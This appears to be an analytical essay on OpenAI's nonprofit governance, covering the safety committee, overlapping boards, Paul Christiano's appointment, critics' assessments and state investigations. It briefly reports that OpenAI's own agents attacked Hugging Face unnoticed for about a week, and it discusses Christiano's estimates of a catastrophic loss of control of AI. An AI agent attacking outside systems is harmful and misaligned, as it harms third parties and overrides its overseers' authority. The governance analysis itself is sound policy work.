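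The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public example of OpenAI putting safety ahead of a launch. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, credits the company's researchers with raising the concerns and does not mention the committee. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont also describes a wider push within the industry to slow down, so OpenAI might have made the same decision without a nonprofit in charge. The public cannot tell whether the committee was involved privately or whether the company's directors were following their duty to consider only the mission.

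### Two boards with nearly the same members

Apart from the committee, the nonprofit has the power to replace the company's directors, but most of its own directors sit on the company's board, so they would be removing themselves. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who was not on the company's board.

In July, on the day it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced that David Vélez and Robin Vince would join both boards. Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank and Vince runs the American bank BNY, both of which are OpenAI customers. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, so appointing them was one of the few visible uses of its Class N stock.

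According to *Not For Private Gain*, six of the ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo runs Quora, a major customer. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, also cites a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after its agreement with California. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras. Directors with interests like these could also lose money outside OpenAI if they voted to slow it down, though none of this proves that a director put business ahead of the mission.

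### Paul Christiano's appointment

California and Delaware had required the nonprofit to add a second director from outside the company's board by late October 2026. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee. The OpenAI Foundation describes him as "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and says he will attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He remains an adviser to the US government's AI testing centre, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

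When Christiano joined the board, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, OpenAI should get little credit for the committee's private work until someone outside can check it.

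Christiano's appointment left the nonprofit with two directors out of 11 who do not sit on the company's board. They cannot outvote the other nine, but he could have more influence on the smaller committee, where technical knowledge counts for more. He can also question what the company's managers tell the committee, which is valuable if the committee has no staff of its own.

### How the critics graded OpenAI

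Not For Private Gain's assessment, completed before Christiano's appointment, covers 20 commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general. It marks five as met, three as potentially broken and eight as presumably met, which means only that the group had seen no public sign of a breach. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. Staff at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI wrote the assessment. Both organisations campaigned against the original restructuring plan, but the assessment also marks commitments in OpenAI's favour.

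The *OpenAI Report Card* is harsher. Its makers had already complained to California's attorney general in May 2026 that the board lacked independent oversight. OpenAI had its own reasons to present its governance favourably, because it was preparing to list on the stock market and both attorneys general were watching it.

| Question | What is documented | Critics' judgement | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|---|
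| Can the committee delay a model? | Kolter testified to two formal requests | Not For Private Gain: commitment met | Nobody pushed back |
| Does safety come before profit? | The company's certificate requires it in safety decisions | Not For Private Gain: potentially broken, given the incidents | Jain: "an extremely high bar" |
| Does the nonprofit have enough support for oversight? | No dedicated oversight staff publicly known by September | Not For Private Gain: potentially broken | Taylor: safety work belongs to the company |
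| Is the nonprofit's board separate? | Two of 11 directors sit outside the company's board | *OpenAI Report Card*: minimum met, "but not the intent" | Taylor: Christiano will strengthen oversight |

The *OpenAI Report Card* overstates its case when it says that OpenAI "removed safety from its mission". OpenAI did drop the word from a mission statement, but the nonprofit's legal purpose is in its certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain marks the commitment to keep the mission unchanged as met. The *Report Card*'s criticism of the boards is better supported, because readers can check the number of directors. It calls Christiano's appointment "the bare minimum", which is accurate about the number of directors but gives no weight to whom the nonprofit chose.

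### California's continuing investigation

In 2026, the attorney general's office confirmed an investigation to Aguilar and Bracy, whose coalition had urged California to act, but they do not describe its scope. The *OpenAI Report Card* cites a Politico report from 4 September that the office was also investigating the Hugging Face incident. This may be the same investigation or a separate one, and neither account mentions any findings.

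California could be considering charity law, its AI safety law, or both. Under the safety law, a developer that breaks its own published safety framework faces fines of up to $1 million per violation. A fine would not settle whether the nonprofit's directors had done their duty. If the state pursued the directors, it could ask what the committee knew and whether commercial reasons kept it from acting. Not for Private Gain argued in November 2025 that the attorneys general can step in if the committee, for commercial reasons, fails to halt a dangerous release.

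### Weissman's charge that control is illusory

When OpenAI completed the restructuring, Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He argued that nothing showed the nonprofit had ever made the company follow its values (*OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, The Philadelphia Inquirer).

He overlooked November 2023, when the directors tried to impose their authority on the company, and Kolter's testimony has since weakened his claim further. But no public evidence shows that the nonprofit has won a serious dispute with the company's management. The board gave way when management resisted in 2023, and management did not oppose the delays the committee later asked for.

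If control were worthless, the nonprofit should sell it for almost any price. But investors have not treated it as worthless. They saw the board defeated in November 2023, and a year later they still made much of their money conditional on a restructuring. They may mainly have disliked the profit caps, but they would have little reason to want the board gone if it could never act. Weissman's argument also requires that control stay useless under any future board, and Christiano's appointment shows that the board can change.

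Directors too close to the company to restrain it might also accept a low price for control, or spend the proceeds in ways that suited the company. Weissman had long wanted the money to go to an independent charity, but a regulator strong enough to force that could instead install directors who were more independent.

### Correcting the board and waiting for an emergency

Defenders of nonprofit control answer that directors who fail to use it are breaching their duty, and that the state should make them do better or replace them. This is legally correct, since a charity's directors cannot use their own neglect of an asset to justify selling it.

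It is hard to get anyone to correct the nonprofit's directors. Aprill and colleagues describe Delaware as "remarkably hands-off" in regulating nonprofits and note that state regulators have depleted budgets. Directors can sometimes sue, but Delaware lets only a charity's members bring a claim in its name. Directors are often members, so Kolter or Christiano might be able to sue if the nonprofit's rules make them members. The directors who left after losing the 2023 board dispute said little about why they left and did not seem likely to continue it.

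The other reply is that control may matter most in a rare emergency, so a record without interventions proves little. In a year without a dangerous model, a committee that would stop one may look the same as a committee that would not. But 2026 was eventful, so the lack of any known intervention is some evidence that the committee would not step in.

An example with invented numbers shows how much. Suppose an observer at first thinks it equally likely that the committee is vigilant or passive. Because most of its work is confidential, the observer expects that even a vigilant committee would have a 40% chance of getting through 2026 without publicly changing a safety decision. For a passive committee the chance is 80%. Having seen no public change, the observer should lower the chance that the committee is vigilant from one half to one third:

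(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1/3

If the committee's power does good only when the committee is vigilant, the silence has cut the expected value of that power by a third. The nonprofit should then be willing to sell at a lower price, but its control would still have value.

Christiano's forecasts make the emergency argument more pressing. In September he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, though he stressed that these were subjective estimates. In November, according to Wilkins (2026) in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, he put the risk of a broader range of harms within a year, including serious disruption to ordinary life, at about 20%. Wilkins asks why someone who believes this would sit on OpenAI's board. Christiano had already answered that OpenAI could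 significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". If he is even roughly right, the nonprofit would be selling its control shortly before that control was most likely to matter.

But the committee can use its power in an emergency only if it knows about the emergency. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a part-time committee would probably have found out even later. The danger Christiano describes could also arise inside the company, as AI systems speed up AI research, before there is any release to halt. The committee oversees model development as well as releases and can require other safety measures, so it may also be able to stop training, but that depends on documents OpenAI has not published.

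The nonprofit could fix some of these weaknesses without waiting for a court. With the resources the company must give it, it could hire its own technical experts, require the company to report incidents to the committee immediately, and appoint more directors who do not sit on the company's board. These changes would be faster than a sale, which could face a long review by two attorneys general.
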